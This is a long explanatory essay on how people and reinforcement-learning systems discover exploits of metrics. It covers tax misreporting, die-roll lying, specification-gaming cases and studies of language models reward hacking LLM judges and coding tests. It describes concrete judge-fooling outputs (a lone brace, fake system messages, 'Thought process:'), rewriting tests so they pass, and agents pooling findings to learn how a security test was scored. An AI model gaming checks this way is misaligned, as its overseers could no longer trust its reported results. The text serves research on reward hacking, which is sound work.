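To test whether people were conforming to their neighbours or using their knowledge of the refund schedule, Chetty and colleagues followed those who moved. People who went from an area where the practice was rare to one where it was common began to report incomes that brought larger refunds. Those who moved in the opposite direction continued to receive larger refunds. If they had simply been conforming, they should have started to report their income as their new neighbours did, whereas people who had learned the schedule would still know it after moving.

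This asymmetry is strong evidence against simple conformity, but it doesn't rule out a lasting change of attitude. Someone who came to see misreporting as normal in Chicago might still see it that way elsewhere.

Wage earners help to resolve this. Their employers report their pay directly to the tax authority, so they have little chance to lie about it and can increase their credit mainly by changing how much they work, which is legal and needs nobody's permission. Yet they also received larger refunds in areas where many self-employed people reported the ideal income. Their refunds were on average 20% higher in the top tenth of areas than in the bottom tenth. Wage earners who moved showed the same asymmetry. Their refunds rose when they moved to an area where the practice was common but did not fall when they moved away from one.

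The areas could still have differed in other ways, such as the jobs available. Chetty and colleagues therefore looked at the birth of a first child, which makes a family eligible for a much larger credit. Before the birth, wage earners' earnings followed similar paths in both kinds of area. Afterwards, earnings in the areas where the practice was common became more concentrated around the level that brings the maximum credit. A third child, which did not affect the credit in the years they studied, produced no such difference.

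The behaviour of wage earners is hard to explain unless knowledge really differed between neighbourhoods. The self-employed in the same places presumably differed in knowledge too, and local rates of tax compliance explained little of the variation in their behaviour. Ignorance was therefore a major restraint on this exploit. We can't tell from the study, or from the Chicago figure of 7.4%, how many people would misreport if everyone understood the schedule. The Chicago figure includes wage earners among the claimants and leaves out anyone who knew the schedule and told the truth.

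### Managers who learn a measure

People can also discover exploits on their own by working under the same metric for long enough. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes this in an American federal job-training programme that judged several hundred local agencies by numerical performance measures. Local managers gradually learned to game the measures. When the federal agency noticed and revised them, the managers began learning to game the new ones.

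In a 2004 paper on gaming responses to explicit incentives, Courty and Marschke showed that training agencies had some choice over when to report a trainee as having finished, and used it to improve their scores. An agency judged by how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme could delay the paperwork for those still unemployed.

This pattern is what one would expect if managers noticed more ways to raise a score as they gained experience. If they had known every exploit from the first day, and their scruples and rewards had stayed constant, gaming should have started at once. But experience could also have shown them that nobody punished gaming, or that other agencies did it, and either would have made them more willing to game the measures. Courty and Marschke conclude that a government should expect to monitor and revise its measures repeatedly, which is sensible under either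 explanation.

### Lies that anyone can think of

Some exploits take no ingenuity to find. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked students in Switzerland to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a number from one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and reporting a six paid nothing. Because the roll was private, anyone who understood the instructions could see how to cheat by claiming five francs whatever they had rolled, with no risk of being caught.

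The experimenters couldn't tell whether any particular person had lied, but they knew how often each number should come up. If everyone had been honest, about 17% of participants would have reported a five. About 35% did, from which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that around 20% of people lied as much as they could. Only about 6.5% reported a six. Nobody had a financial reason to claim a six falsely, so these people were presumably honest, and for each of them there should be five more honest people who rolled something else. That puts the estimated share of fully honest participants at 39%. Many of the others lied only partly, for example by claiming a four when they could have claimed a five.

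Other experiments have produced similar results. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes made little difference. In the Swiss game, an honest participant would earn 2.5 francs on average and a determined liar 5, so someone who lied as much as the average participant in the combined data would earn about 3.1.

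These results are strong evidence against the view that people game metrics whenever they know how. The participants knew the exploit and faced no penalty for using it, yet they passed up most of the money they could have made. However, the sums were small and the participants knew that researchers would study their answers, so an executive whose bonus is at stake may behave differently.

Abeler and colleagues also tested something close to Dechow and Tan's theory. They led some participants to expect that many others would report the high-paying result, but this had no detectable effect on what those participants reported. This suggests that believing that a lie is common is not enough to make people tell it. The result doesn't refute Dechow and Tan, because a stranger's behaviour in a laboratory is much weaker reassurance than a lawyer's account of what other clients do.

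### Delegating the lie

People's willingness to use an exploit can still change a great deal while the exploit stays the same. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the die-roll task in which some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report for them. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest.

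Participants were less honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine, and how much less depended on how they gave their instructions. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for what the machine should report for each number on the die. The share was between 12% and 16% among those who only set a goal, by choosing how far the machine should favour profit over accuracy.

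The lie was equally obvious and paid the same in every version. A participant who turns a dial towards profit gets the same result as one who writes "if the die shows a two, report a six", but doesn't have to spell out the lie. Most people seem much more comfortable with the dial.

The experiment also lends some support to the view that contact made the exploit seem acceptable as well as spreading the idea. It shows that people who refuse an exploit in one setting may use it in another, so willingness isn't a stable trait that an employer can measure once. An executive who would never have written a false date on a form herself might well have let her lawyers and finance staff "optimize" the timing of her options. After the scandal, many executives said they had not been directly involved.

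### Plain lies and technical schemes

The experiments and the field studies seem to disagree about human nature because they concern different kinds of exploit. Cheating in the die-roll task takes no ingenuity, so the amount of cheating depends almost entirely on people's willingness to do it. Giving participants another hour to think, or a consultant, would barely change the result. The same is true of padding an expense claim, or of booking January's sales in December once a manager realizes that he controls the date.

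To backdate stock options, executives had to understand accounting rules, tax law and reporting deadlines, and most didn't. The first restraint on schemes like this is that few people can work them out, and scruples begin to matter only when someone explains the scheme.

The tax credit falls in between, and it shows that a lie can be obvious without the exploit being obvious. Every self-employed person knows that she could report a false income, but in many neighbourhoods hardly anyone knew which false income would pay best.

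The willingness to cheat measured in die-roll experiments may not carry over to technical schemes. A person who reports a five after rolling a two knows that she is lying. Someone who approves an option grant on her lawyer's advice may see only a favourable date and some paperwork, and the people Mohliver interviewed said they had not thought of backdating as clearly wrong. If complexity generally hides wrongdoing in this way, people will have the weakest scruples about the exploits they are least likely to think of. Ignorance would then be the main restraint on those exploits, and a single adviser who explained one could do a lot of damage. The evidence for this is thin, though. The more visible companies seem to have avoided the insurance shelter even though promoters were selling it, so complexity doesn't remove every inhibition.

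Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which participants work under an invented pay scheme that has an obscure exploit. They would tell one group nothing about the exploit, explain it neutrally to a second, and explain it to a third while adding that their peers use it. The difference in exploit use between the first two groups would measure the effect of learning about the exploit, and any further increase in the third would measure the effect of permission.

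The human evidence so far supports the thesis for technical exploits but not for obvious ones. A cashier who has worked an unwatched till for ten years without stealing has shown some honesty, at least in that setting, because she almost certainly noticed that she could take the money. We can infer much less about the honesty of a chief executive who never backdated a stock option in the 1990s, unless we know that someone had told her how.

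## How reinforcement learning finds exploits

An executive who had never heard of backdating usually had to learn of it from someone else, but a system trained by RL can find an exploit by accident and then learn to repeat it.

### From accident to habit

Suppose a policy (the system being trained) is learning to play a video game, with the game's points as the metric. In each round of training it plays 1,000 games. It scores 10 points in each of 999 games, but in the other its character happens to bump into a corner and sets off a bug worth an extra 100 points.

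The average score is 10.1, so the game with the bug is 99.9 points above average and each of the others is 0.1 below. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how probable each action is. In a basic form of RL, each game contributes an adjustment of

(score − average score) × (the change in parameters that makes this game's actions more probable)

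Each ordinary game makes the policy slightly less likely to repeat what it did, while the game with the bug makes it much more likely to bump into the corner.

If each round of training doubles the odds of the bug, odds of 1 to 999 become roughly even after ten rounds. After 15 rounds, the policy triggers the bug in 97% of its games. Real training is less regular, and an exploit can disappear. When the chance of the bug is 2 in 1,000, for example, about one round in seven will not contain it. The policy can learn the exploit without understanding the bug or planning to use it, as long as rewarded accidents recur often enough for training to build on them.

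The loop can also build exploits that need too many steps to be found by accident. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of the creators of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, describes its training as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. Training tries variations, keeps what works and then tries variations on that. Over 40 days, a later version called AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that Go players had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. The designers wanted the program to win at Go, so these sequences were not exploits, but the same process can build an exploit if each step towards it raises the score a little.

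Several well-known exploits come from evolutionary methods, which work in a similar way but usually vary the system itself instead of its individual actions. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with a method from the 1970s. In each round they made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters and played one game with each copy. They ranked the copies by score and replaced the network with a weighted average of the best 50. The top copy gets about 8% of the weight, regardless of its winning margin. The next round's copies are variations of this new network, so a lucky copy shifts the search towards itself, much as a lucky game does in RL.

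### Millions of attempts

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated characters to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Six strategies emerged. Their standard set-up reached the fourth after 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours at more than 1,000 games a second. The fifth, which exploited a flaw in the simulator, appeared after 380 million games.

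Managers consider far fewer options, though nobody has a comparable count. A manager who thought of a new strategy every minute of every working day would need more than 3,000 years to reach 380 million.

The comparison makes the machine's search look larger than it was, because most of those games were nearly identical to the ones before them. A manager also wastes fewer ideas because she knows her business. Still, the size of the search mattered. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience in each update to a quarter of the standard amount or less, training never reached the fourth strategy.

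### Exploits that a person could have found

All these attempts would add little if people would have thought of the same exploits anyway. For each documented case, one can ask whether a competent person would have thought of the exploit if she understood the task, knew how the scorer worked and wanted only a high score. The classic cases are old, and the systems in them were much weaker than today's.

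The most famous example, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The metric was the game's score, which a player raises by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. An RL agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

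A person who wanted only points would very likely have thought of this after noticing that the targets came back. OpenAI expected that the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. If so, people stay out of the lagoon mostly because of what they think a race is for. The researchers did not foresee the exploit, but they were choosing a test for racing agents and had no reason to look for easy points.

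In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the score depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down. If the blocks are equally tall, this raises the bottom face as high as stacking does and earns the same score. Anyone who knew the scoring rule and had a block in hand could have worked this out.

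Programmers would have had even less trouble finding an exploit described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it, had to fix a faulty sorting program. It was scored on how many tests the repaired program passed, and these tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. A human coder would know that this repaired nothing, and Lehman and colleagues remark that people write such tests with human coders in mind.

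In a more recent case, reinforcement learning found a method that experts already knew and had rejected. Researchers trained an RL controller to hold a plasma steady inside a fusion reactor by adjusting its magnetic coils. Dharna and colleagues quote one of the researchers, Martin Riedmiller, who recalls that the controller used coils meant for another purpose. This kept the plasma stable, which was the metric, but put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The reactor's engineers had always avoided using the coils this way because of the strain, and they asked the researchers not to do it again.

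In these four cases the systems used exploits that people had declined to use or would have found with little effort. The boat is therefore weak evidence for Schneier's claim that AI systems search more widely than people, although it fits his point that they lack a sense of context.

### Exploits that were new to people

The Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player jumps between platforms for points, has one exploit that people knew about and another that they apparently didn't. In the known exploit, the network repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the edge with it and collected the points for killing the enemy. Accounts differ on why this worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the points earned the player an extra life to replace the one it had lost, while Lehman and colleagues write that the game did not count the lost life.

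In the other exploit, the network finished the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. The previous record for a trained system was about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers had not known of it after decades of play, though they had worked on a different version. This is good evidence that search found something people had not.

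Training did not reliably find the bug, however. Of three main training runs on Q\*bert, only one had an average score high enough to reflect the bug, and even that run's finished network triggered it in only eight of 30 test games. None of the three runs of a competing evolutionary method averaged more than 13,000 points.

The exploit in hide-and-seek was also new to the people who built the game. At each moment, the seekers earned a point if they could see any hider and lost a point if they could see none. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and to lock the ramps in place far away, so that the seekers could not use them to climb in. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let a character push itself along without touching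 the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it.

A person could not have thought of box surfing from ordinary knowledge of boxes, but someone who spent long enough with the controls might have discovered it, as video game players often discover glitches. It is hard to say how much box surfing helped the seekers, because their score did not jump clearly when they learned it. The hiders soon responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter.

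In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the shooting game Doom, then used an evolutionary method to train a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The metric was how long the controller survived while monsters threw fireballs at it, up to 2,100 time steps. In early experiments, the controller exploited the imitation by moving in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish.

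These tricks relied on errors in the imitation, so they were useless in the real game. With little randomness in the imitation, the controller survived for an average of 2,060 steps in the imitation but only 196 in the real Doom, slightly fewer than the 210 from random play. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, its errors became harder to exploit. The best setting gave 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. At the lowest randomness setting, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so high scores came from a broken simulator rather than a clever exploit. The controller also received the imitation's internal state, which a human player would not see.

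Some exploits are obscure only to the people responsible for the task. In another case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm in 1997 to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Designs scored better when they put less force on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. The algorithm produced designs that applied a force too large for the program to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score. A programmer who knew about such overflows might have proposed this, though an aircraft engineer probably wouldn't have.

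Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the perfect scores appeared almost immediately. An exploit that would not occur to an expert can evidently be common among random designs. Lehman and colleagues also describe a legitimate solution that was common in this way, in small two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook design makes subtle turns to the left and right, which require such precise settings that only a tiny fraction of possible designs achieve them. Many more designs spin towards the light, and evolution often produced those, which also turned out to be more robust.

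In the discovery model, the share of exploits, *e*, can therefore be far higher for a machine than for a person working on the same problem. So a machine may find an exploit that experts have missed, even if it doesn't make many more attempts than they would.

### Stronger search and better starting points

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues warned that a very good RL algorithm might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Something like this later happened in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Dharna and colleagues report that it succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate. But the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. While it hallucinated, every monster kept changing its appearance, and when a nearby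 one happened to look like the Oracle, the scorer recorded a success.

Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that their algorithm explored more deeply because it also rewarded whatever a language model judged to be progress. An experienced NetHack player would know about the hallucinations, but to think of the exploit, the player would also have to realize that the scorer checked only what appeared on the screen.

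A system's starting knowledge can also steer it away from an exploit. In an OpenAI experiment with the building game Minecraft, which Dharna and colleagues also recount, a glitch allowed an agent to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but it still earned the agent a reward. An agent that had first learned from a broad range of human gameplay videos learned to exploit the glitch. An agent that had first learned only from the opening minutes of human games did not. The researchers think this second agent already knew how to craft basic tools properly, and real tools lead to larger rewards later. If an exploit earns less reward in the long run than playing as intended, an RL agent can learn to avoid it.

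Many agents can also search together. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents had pooled their findings, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

### What the case lists leave out

Lists of cases cannot show how often training finds exploits. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues present 26, but estimating a rate would also require knowing how many training runs found nothing and how many exploits were available to find. A run that misses an exploit usually looks like an ordinary run, so nobody writes it up. On the Atari game Seaquest, for example, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs settled on diving to the sea floor and shooting until the oxygen ran out. Those runs don't reveal whether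 the game contains a million-point bug.

The lists also favour surprising exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes through mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. An exploit that any programmer would have expected had little chance of being included. Exploits that were new to people therefore probably make up a larger share of these collections than of all exploits found in training.

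Other omissions make exploits look rarer than they are. When researchers discover one, they often fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended, although most of the stories had spread only by word of mouth. Some exploits must also go unnoticed. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observe that engineers usually catch a simulated robot doing something physically impossible before anyone deploys the system. They worry more about subtle failures that appear only after long or widespread use. A collection of laboratory anecdotes is unlikely to include such failures.

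It is also hard to judge whether a person would have thought of an exploit. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning of an event, to overestimate how predictable it was. The upside-down Lego block seems obvious now, but the people who wrote the scoring rule overlooked it. The Q\*bert bug is easier to judge because people had played the game for decades.

To estimate a rate of discovery, researchers need to know before training begins which exploits exist, as Liu and colleagues did with their simulated regulations. They then need to count how many each run finds.

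## Why training misses most exploits

RL can reinforce only what the policy has sampled. Suppose an exploit would earn a million points, but the policy tries it once in a billion attempts. A training run of 76,800 attempts then has less than a 0.01% chance of including it, and raising the prize to a billion points would not improve those odds. A person could read the rules and work out that the exploit would pay before ever trying it. The training algorithm can't do this. (A language model can reason about its scorer in the course of an attempt, but this helps only if its reasoning happens to go in the right direction.)

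Training also narrows its own search, because more and more of the policy's samples are variations of what has already worked. An exploit that was unlikely at the start may become even less likely later.

If this argument is right, a policy's search should often stay limited after RL, and most exploits of a metric should stay undiscovered. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar prediction. They listed 14 kinds of exploit before training began, measured how often the policy produced each one, and then tracked which ones it picked up during training.

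### Exposure

The metric was the verdict of a judge, a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the source of most of the 14 exploits. These include the lone opening brace, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system message with an order to approve the answer. The last kind, an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

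Exposure is the number of times per training step that the policy can be expected to write an exploit and have the judge accept it:

samples per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Propensity is how often the policy produces the exploit before training rewards it. In these experiments, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 maths problems per step, or 256 answers. If it writes a lone brace in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about three rewarded exploits per step.

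The policy's natural exposure was far lower. At its original rate of 19 worthless answers in 174,760, even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded

256 × 19 ÷ 174,760 ≈ 0.028

exploits per step, or one every 36 steps. The lowest exposure at which any exploit took hold in the main experiments was 1.92, about 70 times higher. In three control runs without any help, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

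At its natural rate, the policy would write about eight worthless answers in a 300-step run, whereas each exploit that did take hold had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The simple discovery model counts an exploit as discovered once an agent has come across it, so it overstates how readily RL learns exploits. A manager who notices a loophole once can use it from then on, but a policy may come across one several times without any lasting change in its behavior.

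### Thirty-six training runs

To see what happens when exploits are more common, Lyu and colleagues planted them. They first took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with worthless ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. An exploit that a judge accepted readily was therefore common in one version and rare in another, which let them separate the effect of the policy's propensity to use an exploit from the effect of the judge's mistakes.

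The 36 main experiments used seven judges. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of those runs, and the exploit that the policy produced most often did so in only two. In five of the 12, the first exploit to take hold led on neither measure.

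Six further runs made the contest sharper. Lyu and colleagues planted only two exploits in each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. The policy produced one of the pair more often, but the judge accepted the other more readily. The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and the exploit with the higher exposure took hold first every time. Two of these runs, both with the same judge, show why neither factor is enough:

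| Run | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Took hold first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| A | Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Promise of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure also predicted roughly when an exploit would take hold. Across the main runs, halving the exposure about doubled the number of steps required.

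A judge's overall accuracy was a much worse guide. Huang and colleagues had found that a judge that did well on a fixed set of answers could still break down when a policy trained against it. Lyu and colleagues retested that judge alongside the less accurate model it was developed from. On hard problems, all three versions of the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge, but only one learned to exploit the less accurate one. The more accurate judge was better at grading ordinary answers, but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. A fixed test of ordinary answers would hardly reveal this weakness.

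### Why only hard problems led to gaming

All 12 runs in which an exploit took hold used hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploit took hold, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

The training method explains much of this. It is called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and it compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. An attempt's influence on the policy depends on its advantage:

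(reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. On a hard problem, seven honest attempts fail and the eighth is an exploit that the judge accepts. The average is 0.125, and the exploit's advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem, the judge accepts the same exploit along with five honest answers and rejects the other two. The average is 0.75, and the exploit's advantage is 0.54. If the judge accepts all eight answers, the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

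In the actual runs, an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. The judges accepted worthless answers equally often on both. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference in weight.

By the same formula, an exploit gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. If the judge accepts 65% of ordinary answers to easy problems, an exploit that it accepts 60% of the time will tend to die out, whatever its exposure. Honest ability therefore also restrains gaming. But a model learns little from problems it can already solve, so developers have a reason to avoid them, and this restraint is weakest on harder problems.

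### How one exploit replaces another

The first exploit to take hold does not always last. In run A in the table, the claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") took hold at step 60 and stayed. When Lyu and colleagues repeated this run with a different random seed, the claim of authority took hold at step 50, but the promise of a proof followed at step 70 and had replaced it by the end.

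At the start, the judge accepted only about a fifth of the policy's answers, so a claim of authority, which it accepted 61% of the time, did well above average. Once such claims filled most of each group, the group's average rose towards 61% and they stopped becoming more common. The judge accepted a promise of a proof 90% of the time, so that exploit could still spread if the policy still produced it. In run A the policy had stopped producing it before this could happen, so claims of authority remained the most common exploit.

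Training can miss most exploits and still end in gaming, because a single exploit ruins a run once it crowds out the honest answers. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 kinds of exploit in most of their runs, and no main run took up more than two. When the researchers added a rule that made the judge reject the winning exploit, training soon settled on another.

### Whether larger runs would find rare exploits

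The three control runs are good evidence that a small policy can train for 300 steps without exploiting a judge's loopholes, but weak evidence about the much larger runs that produce commercial models.

The policy in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and was trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers. The monitoring covered 14 known kinds of exploit, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find others. Planting exploits shows which ones spread once the policy produces them fairly often, but not whether a longer or larger run would make a rare exploit common without planting.

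Every run also used 256 samples per step, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of rewarded exploits from the effect of their share of the batch. To raise the policy's natural exploits to an exposure of 1.92 by sampling more, a developer would need about 17,700 samples per step. It is unclear whether that would be enough, because training usually averages over all the samples in a step. Two rewarded exploits make up about 0.8% of a batch of 256 but only about 0.01% of a batch of 17,700, so they might influence the policy far less in the larger batch.

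*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides some evidence that the number of attempts sampled per problem matters. In its 325 training runs, the policy could either solve programming problems or cheat on them, for example by overwriting the tests. With more attempts per problem, exploits could make up half of the policy's answers sooner, presumably because a rare exploit had more chances to appear alongside failed honest answers.

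They also found that a policy which gamed more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The order of the problems also mattered, as did the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the policy. Starting with easy problems tended to speed up gaming, possibly because the hard problems then came last, and those have few honest successes to compete with an exploit. Exposure can therefore rank the exploits within one run, but it does not reliably predict which of several runs with different settings will reach this point first.

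At least one exploit has taken over a training run without being planted. Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on general questions, with a model ten times larger as the judge. By the end, the policy answered 94% of new questions with only "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of its answers. This run drew at most 120,000 samples, less than twice as many as one of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, so scale is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the exploit's propensity was much higher from the start, because that phrase is a natural way to begin a real answer and the policy only had to stop writing early.

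Commercial developers seem to encounter exploits regularly. According to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that exploits had begun to outpace attempts to filter or fix them. This suggests that models find many exploits in large training runs, but it doesn't show that those exploits were rare at the start.

### A few bad examples

The researchers in the judge experiments planted exploits on purpose, but ordinary training data can contain them by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that tests that solution, and it can edit both. The metric is whether the test passes, so the model can succeed by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that it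 always passes.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL alone, only two learned to game the test. The other six got better at the puzzle but missed an exploit that any programmer would recognise, even though the test file was available to them.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them to imitate worked solutions before RL, a common way to prepare a model. They collected 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The filter checked only the metric, so it kept these cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

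After this preparation the models still almost never gamed the test. During RL, however, several began to do so within 100 steps, and one with 7 billion parameters eventually gamed it in 96% of attempts. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training with that model, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The gaming evidently depended on the cheats in the examples.

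The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. It almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a smaller model that had learned gaming from RL alone changed the target. The particular technique seems to have spread through the examples.

The bad examples probably spread more than technique, though. Khalifa and colleagues also gave the trained models ordinary programming problems with some of the tests visible. Before this training, about 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions cheated, for example by copying the expected outputs into the program. Afterwards, 38% did. The puzzle had not taught this cheat, so the model seems to have become more likely to cheat in general. A few bad examples may teach a model both how to cheat and that cheating is acceptable.

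The effect varied considerably between models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did not cheat even after seeing the exploits, and two smaller models gamed the metric less than 20% of the time. Some models needed a higher share of bad examples to learn the exploit, and others did not learn it.

Text about exploits can have a similar effect to examples of them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. In later RL, this model learned to game programming tests faster and more reliably than one that had not seen the documents. Nearly every run did so after 10 to 15 steps. The instructions hinted at the exploits in both cases, so the policy had little exploring to do. Jose and Stastny attribute the effect to both the information in the documents and its favourable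 framing. Agents can also pick up exploits from each other's code or shared memory, according to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. A policy can learn an exploit by any of these routes without finding it by chance.

### When narrow search causes gaming

Narrow exploration doesn't always favour honest strategies, because a policy that explores little tends to settle on the first rewarding strategy it finds, which is sometimes an exploit.

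Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found this in small text-based grid games. Each game has an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward for crossing an arrow in the right direction. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The larger ones ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

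A policy that completed laps could have received an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what the models got by gaming the metric. The models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never sampled the better strategy, so the algorithm had nothing to compare the trick with. A wider search might have led them to play as intended.

Simon's chooser, who takes the first satisfactory option, would do much the same. In Boat Race, the nearest source of reward is one step away, while completing a lap takes many correct moves in a row.

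The second game, Absent Supervisor, is weaker evidence. The agent can take a shortcut that is penalized only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants it to take the longer, safe route either way. Çağatan and Zhao say that the models settled on the shortcut because they never discovered the safe route. But the problem seems to be the metric more than the search. The shortcut goes unpunished when the supervisor is away, so even a policy that had tried both routes would have had little reason to prefer the longer one. When the researchers prompted a model to explore, it did so for a while and then settled on the shortcut anyway.

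Widening the search was also hard. A common remedy, adding a bonus for unpredictable output, changed nothing in either game at a low setting and made the models write nonsense at ten times that setting. The bonus rewards variety in individual words, but completing a lap requires the agent to commit to a different route for many moves. Larger models did not reliably explore more widely either.

### Whether RL can go beyond the original model

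All of this assumes that a policy's starting habits largely determine what RL can find. Researchers have disagreed about how far that is true.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL, mainly on mathematics and programming. They concluded that the original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. RL made successful reasoning more frequent, but often shrank the range of problems a model could solve at all. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers could give it new ways of reasoning.

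NVIDIA researchers reached the opposite conclusion later in 2025 in a paper on a method called ProRL. They argued that with long enough RL on varied enough tasks, a model can learn strategies that the original model doesn't produce even when sampled extensively. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can go beyond the original model, in this case by using a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems.

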